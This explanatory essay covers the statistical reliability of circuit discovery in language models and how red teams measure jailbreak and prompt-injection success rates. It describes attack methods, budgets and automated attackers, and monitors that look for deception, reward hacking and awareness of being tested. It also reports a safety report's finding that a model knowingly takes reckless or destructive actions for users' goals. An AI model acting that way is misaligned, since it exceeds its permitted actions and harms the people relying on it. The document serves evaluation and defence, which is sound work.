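The programs treat a model as a set of parts with connections between them, which researchers call edges. By one common way of counting, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. A typical search has three steps:

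1. Score every edge on many prompts.
2. Combine each edge's scores into one number, usually a sum or an average.
3. Keep the edges with the largest effects.

To score an edge, the researcher pairs each prompt $x$ with an altered prompt $x'$, such as one with different names. The score is

$$S_e(x, x') = Y(x;\; e \leftarrow x') - Y(x)$$

where $Y(x)$ is the model's normal preference for the right answer, and $Y(x;\, e \leftarrow x')$ is its preference when edge $e$ alone carries the signal from the altered prompt. If the preference falls from 4 to 1, the score is −3 and the edge matters a lot.

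Computing exact scores takes two runs of the model per edge per prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts on GPT-2 small. Most researchers therefore use a shortcut called edge attribution patching (EAP). It estimates all the scores at once from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when an activation changes slightly. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

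Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that researchers should treat the circuit they find as a statistical estimate. The prompts are a sample from all the prompts that could show the behaviour, so an edge's average score has a margin of error. In GPT-2 small, an edge's exact scores often had a standard deviation of about half their mean. When the scores were approximated with edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

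Suppose two edges have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.95, and a researcher averages each over 100 prompts. If their scores vary independently across prompts with a standard deviation of half the mean, the weaker edge will score higher in 23% of samples, rising to 36% if the standard deviation equals the mean. The last step of the search can then include one edge in the circuit and leave the other out because of a small difference in their scores.

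To compare two circuits, researchers often use the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one circuit has edges 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has edges 3, 4 and 5, they share two of five edges and the index is 0.4. Two circuits of equal size that share 72% of their edges have an index of only 0.56. A difference in size also lowers the index. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 100-edge circuit scores 0.1, although the two do not conflict. The index counts every edge equally, so two circuits can share the few edges that account for most of their effect and still get a low score.

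### Changing the prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured how much the circuit depends on the sample of prompts. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and an instruction-tuned version of the Llama model on the name task, subject-verb agreement, and completing a sentence with a later year. For each combination of model and task, they made 100 new sets of prompts by sampling at random from the original set with replacement, then repeated the whole search on each set.

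The table gives the average overlap between pairs of the resulting circuits. The error is the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differed from the whole model's.

| Task | Model | Mean Jaccard index | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 11% |
| Names | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 66% |
| Names | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 69% |
| Verbs | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 8% |
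| Verbs | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 80% |
| Verbs | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 75% |
| Years | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 21% |
| Years | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 21% |

The overall mean index was 0.561. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers should call a circuit stable only if its mean index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.8 means that they share about 89% of their edges. Only GPT-2 small's circuit for verbs met the standard, and the search found exactly the same edges for it every time.

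Four of the Llama circuits gave a different answer from the model on about two-thirds or more of the prompts. They would be poor explanations even if they were stable, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits researchers would want to publish. GPT-2 small's circuit for names and the Llama circuits for years are fairer tests because they reproduced most of their models' answers, but their stability was still below 0.8.

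Overlap was higher when Méloux and colleagues generated new sets of prompts (0.790) or paraphrased the existing ones (0.799). They take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable under changes of wording than the individual edges are under sampling noise. But the circuits in those experiments were also much more accurate. On the name task, the error of Llama-3.2-1B's circuits was 66% with resampling and 15% with new sets of prompts, so the experiments may have differed in more than how the prompts were varied.

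### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and ran the search on the Llama-Instruct model with seven combinations of settings. They varied the shortcut for scoring edges, the method for combining the scores, and the substitute value. They then compared each circuit with a median circuit computed from all seven.

For the year task, one combination produced a 10-edge circuit that had an index of 0.086 with the 28-edge median circuit. Given their sizes, the two must have shared 3 of their 35 distinct edges. For the name task, the lowest index was 0.071, or one shared edge out of 14. The year result is more worrying because the two circuits had almost the same error, 20% and 19%, so a researcher comparing errors would have little reason to prefer either one. All seven name circuits had errors of at least 69%.

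Two of the name searches found the same six edges, but with errors of 69% and 82%. The errors probably differ because the searches used different ablation baselines, the values substituted for the rest of the model.

Circuits found with different settings still overlap. Méloux and colleagues changed many settings at once for the year task in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits, which together contained only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. The most common edge was in 91.5% of the circuits, and 94 edges were in at least 30%. A claim about the most common edges would therefore be much safer than a claim about one complete circuit.

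*CIRCUS* (2026) turns this idea into a method. It runs the search under a family of settings, counts how often each edge appears, and sorts the edges into a core, a contingent group and noise. The frequencies apply only to the settings the researcher chose. The experiments covered short factual prompts on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

### When several circuits fit equally well

More data would reduce the instability that comes from sampling, but researchers might still find different circuits. An explanation is non-identifiable if the available kind of evidence cannot distinguish it from alternatives, even with unlimited data. Méloux and colleagues note that their results are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it, since some of the variation could come from small samples or from errors introduced by the shortcuts.

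Méloux, Portet and Peyrard also wrote, with Dirupo, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which gives a minimal example of non-identifiability. A model receives an input of 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the model outputs 1 if either part is 1. A researcher tests possible circuits by setting everything outside them to zero:

| Circuit | Output when the input is 0 | Output when the input is 1 |
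|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 0 | 1 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit does not identify a single one, because A and B are equally small and play identical roles. The researcher can learn more by testing what happens when A is forced to 1 while the input is 0. The whole model then outputs 1, but the circuit with B alone outputs 0 because it leaves A out. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with A alone in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both parts.

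That solution requires the researcher to know where the two pathways are. In a large model, a second pathway may operate only on some prompts, and the researcher may not know which interventions would reveal it. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a real example of this redundancy, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that models sometimes run several imperfect copies of an algorithm in parallel.

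Circuits that share few edges may still carry out the same computation, which would make the disagreement mostly harmless. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reports that earlier work found this when it varied the prompts within a task. But in Mahale's own results for GPT-2 small on the name task, across thousands of combinations of settings, the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges, and their agreement in function was barely above chance. Circuits with similar error rates can also differ in function. The two circuits for the year task, with errors of 20% and 19%, could disagree on as many as 39% of prompts.

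A single task may also involve more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes searches on variants of the same task, such as the name task with three people, using 600 prompts to find each circuit and another 200 to test it. Circuits found on one variant often failed on another, and all three models had pairs of name-task variants where neither circuit worked on the other's prompts. If the model solves the variants in different ways, a search on a mixture of them will combine several mechanisms into one circuit, so the choice of prompts affects which mechanisms the circuit includes as well as how precise the result is.

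### Choosing a method and the size of the parts

The search method can affect the circuit more than the task does. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), which calculates the gradient differently. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of parts. A task's circuit consisted of the parts kept for at least half of the prompts.

When circuits were built from attention heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. Much of this similarity between tasks arises because EAP-IG selects the same MLP blocks for both. In two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of its circuits. A researcher who used only EAP-IG might conclude that addition and school science questions rely on much the same mechanism, even though part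 of the overlap comes from the search method.

Li and Subramani then repeated the study with single neurons, the individual numbers inside an MLP block. Their models had between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, but at least 229,000 neurons. To test whether circuits were specific to their tasks, they measured how much accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit, and subtracted the average loss from removing the other tasks' circuits. A difference near zero means a task depends no more on its own circuit than on the others.

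| Parts | Search method | Gap with zero ablation | Gap with mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Neurons therefore do not show the lack of specificity that Li and Subramani found with heads and blocks. Both results hold with either ablation baseline.

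Neither circuits made of heads and blocks nor circuits made of neurons are both specific and consistent. With EAP-IG, typically 88.6% of the heads and blocks that mattered for a single prompt belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 3.9% of the neurons. Removing the neuron circuit for the name task left accuracy unchanged, which was an exception to the general pattern.

The appropriate component size depends on the claim. Someone who plans to disable a dangerous ability by removing whole heads and MLP blocks should expect to damage other abilities, whatever the result for neurons. The neuron result is more relevant to someone who plans to edit neurons, but they would have to check that the chosen neurons matter on new prompts. Li and Subramani used small models and tasks with short answers, so they could not say whether larger models would show the same trade-off.

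### Comparing the model with a random network

A search method can produce a convincing explanation even when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. They had deliberately used a common analysis that did not correct for multiple comparisons.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a similar check for AI. The researcher applies a method to the trained model and records how well the explanation fits. The researcher then replaces the model's weights with random numbers, applies the same method, and repeats this $B$ times. The p-value is

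$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

If 7 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained model, the p-value is 8/101, or 7.9%. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 5%.

The paper tries this on probes, simple models trained to read a property from another model's activations. In one experiment, probes predicted whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the probes identified parts of speech, only those on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random copies.

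Probes on random layers can do well because much of the information is already in the input. For example, "quickly" is usually an adverb, and a random layer scrambles the numbers representing the word without necessarily destroying that information. A probe that beats guessing therefore does not show that the model computed anything useful. Comparison with a randomised model can also support a claim that it did. Probes for the locations of places did clearly better on the final layers of a trained model, Pythia-160m, than on those of its randomised copies.

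The paper calls this kind of correction "a low bar". Passing it shows that the trained model differs from a random one, but not that the explanation is unique. In the example with parts A and B, such a test could not distinguish the circuit with only A from the one with only B. The experiments also covered only probes, although the formula could apply to circuits.

The researcher also has to choose what to randomise. With the location probes, the paper kept the model's initial representations of words and randomised only the later layers. A researcher could instead randomise a single layer or use a partly trained model. A partly trained model will often be harder to beat than a random one, so a researcher who picks the comparison after seeing the results can make an explanation look better or worse.

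### Guarantees against changes in the examples

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove unstable parts from a circuit instead of only measuring how unstable it is. Their method randomly deletes a share of the examples, runs an ordinary search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a part only if the results show that the search would select it in more than a set share (for example, 95%) of such runs.

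This gives a guarantee about how many examples someone could add, remove or replace without overturning the result. If the method deletes each example with probability $p$ and requires a share of more than $\tau$, the number of edits it can tolerate is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For image models, Anani and colleagues used 50 images per category, with $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$. Suppose someone replaces one image. In 60% of runs, the method deletes that image anyway, so the result stays the same. The other 40% of runs could all change, but a part that appeared in more than 95% of runs would still appear in more than 55%, which is a majority. With two replacements, only 36% of runs would be sure to stay the same, and the part could lose its majority. The guarantee therefore covers one edit.

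Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays unchanged, but their proof covers only the majority vote, not whether a part stays above the 95% threshold. If someone reran the full procedure on the edited examples, a part could now appear in 60% of runs, which is a majority but below the threshold, and they would have to leave it out.

For language tasks, the guarantees covered between 8 and 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts. The largest guarantees required deleting 99% of the prompts, leaving an average of one prompt per run. These circuits tolerate many edits partly because each run uses so little data.

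On image categories from the same source as the examples, the certified circuits reached 95% accuracy with about half as many parts as ordinary circuits, which reached 83%. On three language tasks in GPT-2 small, both kinds of circuit reached 100% accuracy, but the certified ones used 58%, 38% and 75% fewer edges.

The reported reductions in circuit size for language tasks may be somewhat too high. Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of deletion rate and threshold for each task and reported the most accurate one, choosing the smallest circuit when several tied, including at 100%. A combination chosen in advance would have given a fairer estimate of what another researcher could expect.

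The guarantee also covers only changes to the examples, not a switch from EAP-IG to RelP, a different ablation baseline, or a change from heads to neurons. Stability does not make a circuit correct either, since a program that returned the same 100 edges for every set of prompts would be stable under any number of edits.

### Interpretability in safety reports

Some safety reports already use interpretability to support conclusions about a model's motives or awareness. In its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive". This matters because a model that knowingly breaks rules needs a different remedy from one that misunderstands them.

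Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, shows some of the choices behind such analyses. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that report, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few "features", which researchers then label. The labels included "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The summary gives three of Anthropic's choices:

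- The activations came from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
- The autoencoder was trained on a snapshot of the model from post-training, the stage that shapes its behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text.
- Anthropic used gradients to identify the features that affected the model's behaviour.

Anyone who uses this method also has to choose how many features the autoencoder can learn, how many can be active at once, and how to label them.

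The results on circuits do not show how reliable these features are. A sparse autoencoder does not search for a set of edges, so an index of 0.56 between circuits does not measure how often two teams would find the same "guilt" feature. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites more direct evidence from Heap and colleagues (2025), who found apparently interpretable features in models with random weights. A feature's label by itself is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the concept.

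Even a well-labelled feature may not support a claim about awareness. A feature for wrongdoing could be active because the model judges its own action to be wrong, or because the conversation mentions passwords and deleted files. Researchers could compare the feature's activity when the model does and does not have permission for an action, keeping the rest of the text as similar as possible.

Researchers can also change a model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes, a technique called steering. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic looked for internal signs that Mythos Preview represented its situation as a test when its output didn't mention one, and then suppressed those signs to see whether its behaviour changed. A change would be stronger evidence than activity alone, because it would show that the suppressed activations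 had an effect. But the result can depend on which layer researchers alter and how strongly. A large enough disturbance can change behaviour whatever the altered activations represent, so the experiment needs a comparison in which researchers suppress something unrelated by the same amount.

According to *Section 4b* of the same outside summary, Anthropic also monitored training with an automated system that periodically sampled transcripts and looked for features related to deception, reward hacking and awareness of being tested. Such a system needs a threshold for how active a feature must be before it flags a transcript.

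Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain deception. A low threshold might flag 50 of those and 1% of the harmless ones, or 1,049 in total. A higher threshold might flag 30 of the deceptive transcripts and 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 130 in total. A company that reported the share of flagged transcripts as its rate of deception would report 1.05% in the first case and 0.13% in the second. The second figure is much closer to the true rate of 0.1%, even though the higher threshold misses more of the deception.

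## Attack budgets and the definition of success in red teaming

Red teamers commonly use two kinds of attack on AI systems. In a jailbreak, the attacker tries to get a model to help with a request it should refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, while working for somebody else, hoping the model will follow them.

A red team may need only one success to show that a system has a flaw. If an email assistant forwards private messages to a stranger once, its developer knows it needs fixing, however many attempts the testers needed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, accept this use of red teaming as an "existence proof". Their objections concern the attack success rate, which researchers use to rank models by safety and attacks by strength.

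### What the rate counts

The rate is usually a share of goals rather than of attacks, and in a jailbreak study a goal is normally one harmful request. When testers attack each request several times, they have to combine the results somehow. Suppose they try three attacks on four requests:

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | Success | Success | Failure | Failure |
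| Attack B | Failure | Failure | Success | Failure |
| Attack C | Success | Failure | Failure | Failure |

Four of the 12 attempts succeeded, or 33%. The best single attack, A, worked on two of the four requests, or 50%. Three of the four requests, or 75%, had at least one successful attack. A paper could call any of these figures the attack success rate, and more technical names can be ambiguous too. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one research team used "Top-1" for the kind of figure that is 75% here, while another used it for the kind that is 50%. Attack A would probably succeed on less than 50% of new requests, because the testers picked it after seeing how it did on these four.

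Repeated replies to the same request cause a similar problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* takes an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported that the model gave a harmful reply to four of the prompts, or 1.2%. If one harmful reply was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 replies were harmful, or 0.2% to 1.2%. The share of harmful replies is closer to what users would experience, but nobody can calculate it from the published figures.

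### From one try to many

If each of $K$ independent tries succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

This is the same quantity as pass@k in a capability test. To get the attack success rate for a whole set of requests, the tester averages it over the requests, each of which has its own $p$. As with pass@10, systems that score the same on one try can then end up far apart. Here are three systems, each tested on 100 requests, that all fail 2% of the time on a single try:

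| Tries per request | Every request has a 2% chance | Ten requests have a 20% chance, the rest none | Two requests always succeed, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% | 2% |
| 200 | 98% | 10% | 2% |

A persistent attacker will eventually get almost anything from the system in the first column. The system in the last column has two vulnerabilities, which its developer could find and fix. Both systems have the same single-try success rate, so a tester who reports only that rate hides this difference.

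For a given average single-try success rate, the rate after $K$ independent tries is highest when every request has the same chance of success. Putting the average into the formula therefore gives a ceiling, and how far the actual rate falls below it shows how unevenly the weaknesses are spread. Anthropic's safety reports contain enough figures to check this for prompt injection. The table combines results for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and Opus 5 from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models.

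| Model | One try | More tries | Reported rate | Ceiling from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 10 | 3.6% | 4% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 6% |

The formula is fairly accurate over 10 or 15 tries. Over 100 or 200 it overstates the danger, presumably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If every scenario had been equally weak, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 would have exceeded 78.6% by the eighth try. But a reader who knew only the single-try rate of 4.7% for Opus 4.5 would make a worse mistake in the other direction, by underestimating the 63% reached with more tries.

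Few developers publish enough data to draw even a rough curve. In the 2026 safety documents that VentureBeat compared, Anthropic reported prompt injection results for Opus 4.8 at several different attempt counts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google gave no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

### A comparison of 392 tries with one

Chouldechova and colleagues show how the number of tries can determine which attack looks best. Huang and colleagues had compared two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. Their method, Generation Exploitation, scored 0.89, and GCG, a well-known method that alters the request by automated search, scored 0.31, so they concluded that theirs was more effective.

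Generation Exploitation sampled eight replies to each request under each of 49 settings, such as different temperatures, for a total of 392 replies per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and a judge decided whether it was a success. GCG ran 500 search steps per request, but the judge assessed only one reply, produced at the end. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time, so Generation Exploitation's success rate of 0.89 may be due more to the number of tries than to the method.

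Chouldechova and colleagues tested 49 settings on two Llama 2 models, sampling 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each setting. The success rate for a single try stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature.

These results are consistent because a higher temperature spreads the chances of success over more requests. Suppose that at a low temperature, 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the others never do. The success rate is 20% after one try or 49. At a higher temperature, the first 20 might succeed 80% of the time and the other 80 might succeed 5% of the time. The single-try average is still 20%, but after 49 tries the rate is about 94%. A researcher who looked only at the 49-try rate would conclude that the higher temperature had made the model much easier to attack, although an attacker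 with one try would do no better than at the low temperature.

Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, counting a request as a success if any of roughly 50 tries worked. For comparison, they also sent the unmodified requests, without a jailbreak, but only once each. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent 160 of those unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and reached a success rate of 0.83. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods had scored 0.88 on that model, and most had scored below 0.6.

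Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing the 0.83 and 0.88 directly because they did not use the same judge as Chu and colleagues, though they expect the two judges to agree on most replies. The judge matters more when prompts are repeated, since each extra reply is another chance to mislabel a harmless one as a success. The experiment also covers only one old model at a very high temperature, which an attacker can set only if the developer allows it or the model's weights are public, so it does not show that most jailbreaks are useless against current systems. The result does mean that a method tested with 50 tries needs to beat 50 plain repetitions before anyone credits the method itself, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that comparison as a standard baseline.

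### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. One is conceptual coherence, which requires that the estimands, the quantities the rates are supposed to estimate, are worth comparing. Comparing the best of 392 replies with a single reply fails this condition. It is like judging a new drug by comparing two-year survival with the drug to three-year survival without it. A larger sample or a significance test cannot correct the mistake.

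Their other condition is measurement validity, meaning that the rates accurately estimate those quantities. A comparison can fail it even with equal numbers of tries, for instance if some test requests are not really harmful or the judge makes more errors on one model's replies than on another's.

The tester needs a threat model to define the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues propose that it specify what counts as success, the attacker's likely goals, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources and knowledge. For example, a tester could state that the attacker wants an email assistant to reveal private messages, does not know the assistant's system prompt, and can send ten emails before somebody notices. The attack success rate then estimates the probability that such an attacker succeeds.

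The definition of success can change a result as much as the number of tries. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tested whether Fable 5.1's safeguards would stop the model from helping with cyber attacks, and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and found that all 11 involved only requests that its policy allows. One consisted of identifying and repairing a flaw. Four of the other ten ended with a working exploit, but in each case a second, less capable model had supplied critical steps.

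The testers therefore had 11 successes if every candidate counts, four if any working exploit counts, and none if Fable 5.1 has to produce the exploit alone. Anthropic stresses the last count and expects that less capable models could achieve similar results unaided. If so, Fable 5.1 added little to the danger. Otherwise the last count isn't reassuring, because an attacker can use a working exploit no matter which model did which part of the work. Running the same tasks with the weaker model alone would test Anthropic's expectation.

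### What else belongs to the budget

An attack budget includes computation and access to the model as well as the number of attempts. Huang and colleagues could have defended their comparison by measuring the budget in computation, since a GCG run with 500 search steps may well use more computation than sampling 392 replies. They would then have had to give both methods equal computation and report the success rate for each. GCG also requires the model's weights, which attackers do not have for most commercial models.

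Anthropic's tests in September 2026 show how much these other resources vary, even within one company's report:

| Resource | Examples |
|---|---|
| Tries | 10 per scenario for attacks on a web browsing agent; 200 per scenario for coding and computer use |
| Exchanges with the model | Up to 400 calls for an automated attacker, with feedback on what the safeguards blocked |
| Human time | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests by Trajectory Labs |
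| Knowledge of the test | An attacker trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used to score it |
| Knowledge of the target | Browser attacks developed against Opus 4.7 and reused on later models |

The last two rows concern adaptation, meaning how far the attacker can adjust to the defence. Testers who reuse a fixed set of old attacks may find that a new model resists all of them, and learn little about attacks designed for it. The general prompt injection benchmark behind the Opus 5 figures uses attacks that people submitted to public competitions. Models that were targets in those competitions tend to do worse, because people had tailored attacks to them. Anthropic now leaves such models out of its comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, but each remaining model faces attacks made for some other model.

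Changing the set of attacks can also change a model's score, even if the number of tries stays the same. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the success rate against Opus 5 within 15 tries was 2.0% on this benchmark. Anthropic reported a rate of 4.8% in its September report, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks. It had also begun testing with its usual filters on, which pass some requests to an older model, so the new attacks may not explain the whole difference.

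A stronger attacker can even reverse a ranking. Gray Swan, a security company, ran two versions of its automated attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 tries at each. It had trained the newer version for longer and on more varied attacks. The percentages are shares of all attempts, and the figures in brackets are the numbers of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded:

| Model | Older attacker | Newer attacker | Newer attacker, with extra safeguards |
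|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

Opus 5 looks more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, but Fable 5.1 looks clearly better against the newer one. The names in the table are also slightly misleading, because filters passed many of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Opus 4.8. With the newer attacker, the filters passed on about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was against Opus 4.8. The figures therefore fairly describe what a customer would get but are a poor measure of Fable 5.1 itself.

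Anthropic calls the threat model in these tests deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually do not know the exact deployment and risk detection if they keep trying. This is a good reason not to read 56.87% as a forecast, but a weaker reason to ignore the reversal, because Gray Swan gave the newer attacker the same number of tries at the same scenarios.

### A single-try rate or a curve

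Some testers have good reasons to prefer the single-try rate. If a criminal sends one malicious email to 1,000 people, and each person's assistant reads it once, the expected number of victims is 1,000 times the single-try rate. A 2% rate means 20 expected victims, even if some assistants are much more vulnerable than others. The chance that at least one attack succeeds, which would be close to 100% if the outcomes were independent, doesn't measure how many people the criminal harms.

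Detection also limits repetition. Suppose each try succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure gets the attacker caught and shut out with probability $d$. An attacker who keeps going until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}$$

With $p$ at 2% and $d$ at 10%, the attacker's chance of success is 17%, compared with 64% for an attacker who can make 50 attempts without interruption. If only 1% of failures lead to detection, the chance rises from 17% to 67%. A developer who wants to rely on this argument therefore needs evidence about how often it catches attackers and how easily they can return with a new account.

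The success rate over many tries also stops distinguishing between systems once attacks succeed in almost every scenario. Anthropic's extra safeguards cut the newer attacker's success against Opus 5 from 90.93% of attempts to 18.21%, but after 200 tries the attacker had still succeeded in all 40 scenarios. Readers need both figures to see that the safeguards made each attempt less likely to succeed but didn't stop a patient attacker from succeeding in every scenario.

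Testers can avoid choosing between these two partial accounts by reporting a curve that shows the success rate at several numbers of tries. The curve starts with the single-try rate, so readers who want that figure still have it. Publishing the whole curve also removes one of the tester's degrees of freedom, because the tester can't pick the number of tries that gives the most convenient result.

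Two systems' curves can cross, so which system looks more robust can depend on how many tries the attacker gets. In Anthropic's tests of computer use, 0.07% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 0.18% against Opus 5, which favours Fable 5.1. But the two successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came in different scenarios, while all five on Opus 5 came in the same one. After 200 tries in each scenario, the attacker had succeeded in 2 of 14 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and 1 of 14 against Opus 5, which favours Opus 5. Both differences are small enough to be chance, so neither figure establishes which system is more robust.

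Testers who have already made many tries can plot the success rate against the number of tries with little extra work. From 200 recorded outcomes per scenario, they can estimate the rate for any smaller number of tries with the pass@k formula, provided the tries are independent. They have to keep every outcome, though. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of the attack success rate were often ambiguous, with the calculation missing from the accompanying code. They had to run new experiments because the stored results were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

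Evaluators still need to state a threat model for the curve. One try might be a single message or a conversation of 400 calls, and tries are not independent if the attacker learns from each failure. For human red teamers, plotting success against hours worked may be more useful than plotting it against messages sent. A developer could then compare the curve with the time and access it expects real attackers to have.

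### What zero successes can show

Red teams sometimes finish without a single success. The Decoder's article on Opus 5 reported that attacks on its browser agent had failed in all 129 test scenarios, under a headline suggesting that the problem might be solved. To see what such a result can rule out, suppose that the true success rate is $p$ and the $n$ trials are independent. The chance of no successes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

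$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above $3/n$, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time, so $3/n$ serves as a 95% upper limit. For 129 scenarios the limit is 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. That is a useful result, but "zero percent" sounds much stronger.

The scenarios also have to resemble the attacks that the tester is worried about. Anthropic's September test used 110 browser scenarios, with attacks originally developed for an earlier model. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in seven scenarios with the safeguards off and in none with them on. The zero therefore applies to Opus 5 with those safeguards, against those attacks.

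Counting every attempt as an independent trial is a common way to get a misleadingly low upper limit. Anthropic made ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, and the rule of three gives a limit of 0.27% for 1,100 attempts but 2.7% for 110 scenarios. Without safeguards, the 29 successes against Fable 5.1 fell in only 10 scenarios, whereas 29 successes scattered at random would have fallen in about 26. This suggests that the attempts were far from independent. The 2.7% limit, which applies to the chance of a breach within ten attempts, is much safer.

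Clean results are least informative about rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates how often a model would pass a test with no harmful replies, given its true rate of harm. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts:

| True rate of harm | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
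| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Below 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

A developer may also want to show that a new model is safer than an old one. Suppose the harm rate is either 1 in 1,000 or half that, and the model gives no harmful replies to 520 prompts. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable this result is under the two rates, is

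$$\left(\frac{1-0.001}{1-0.0005}\right)^{520} = 0.77$$

Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now put the chance of the higher one at about 44%, so the test has barely separated them. If the rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same clean result would cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of almost 14, so a test of this size can be quite informative about common harms.

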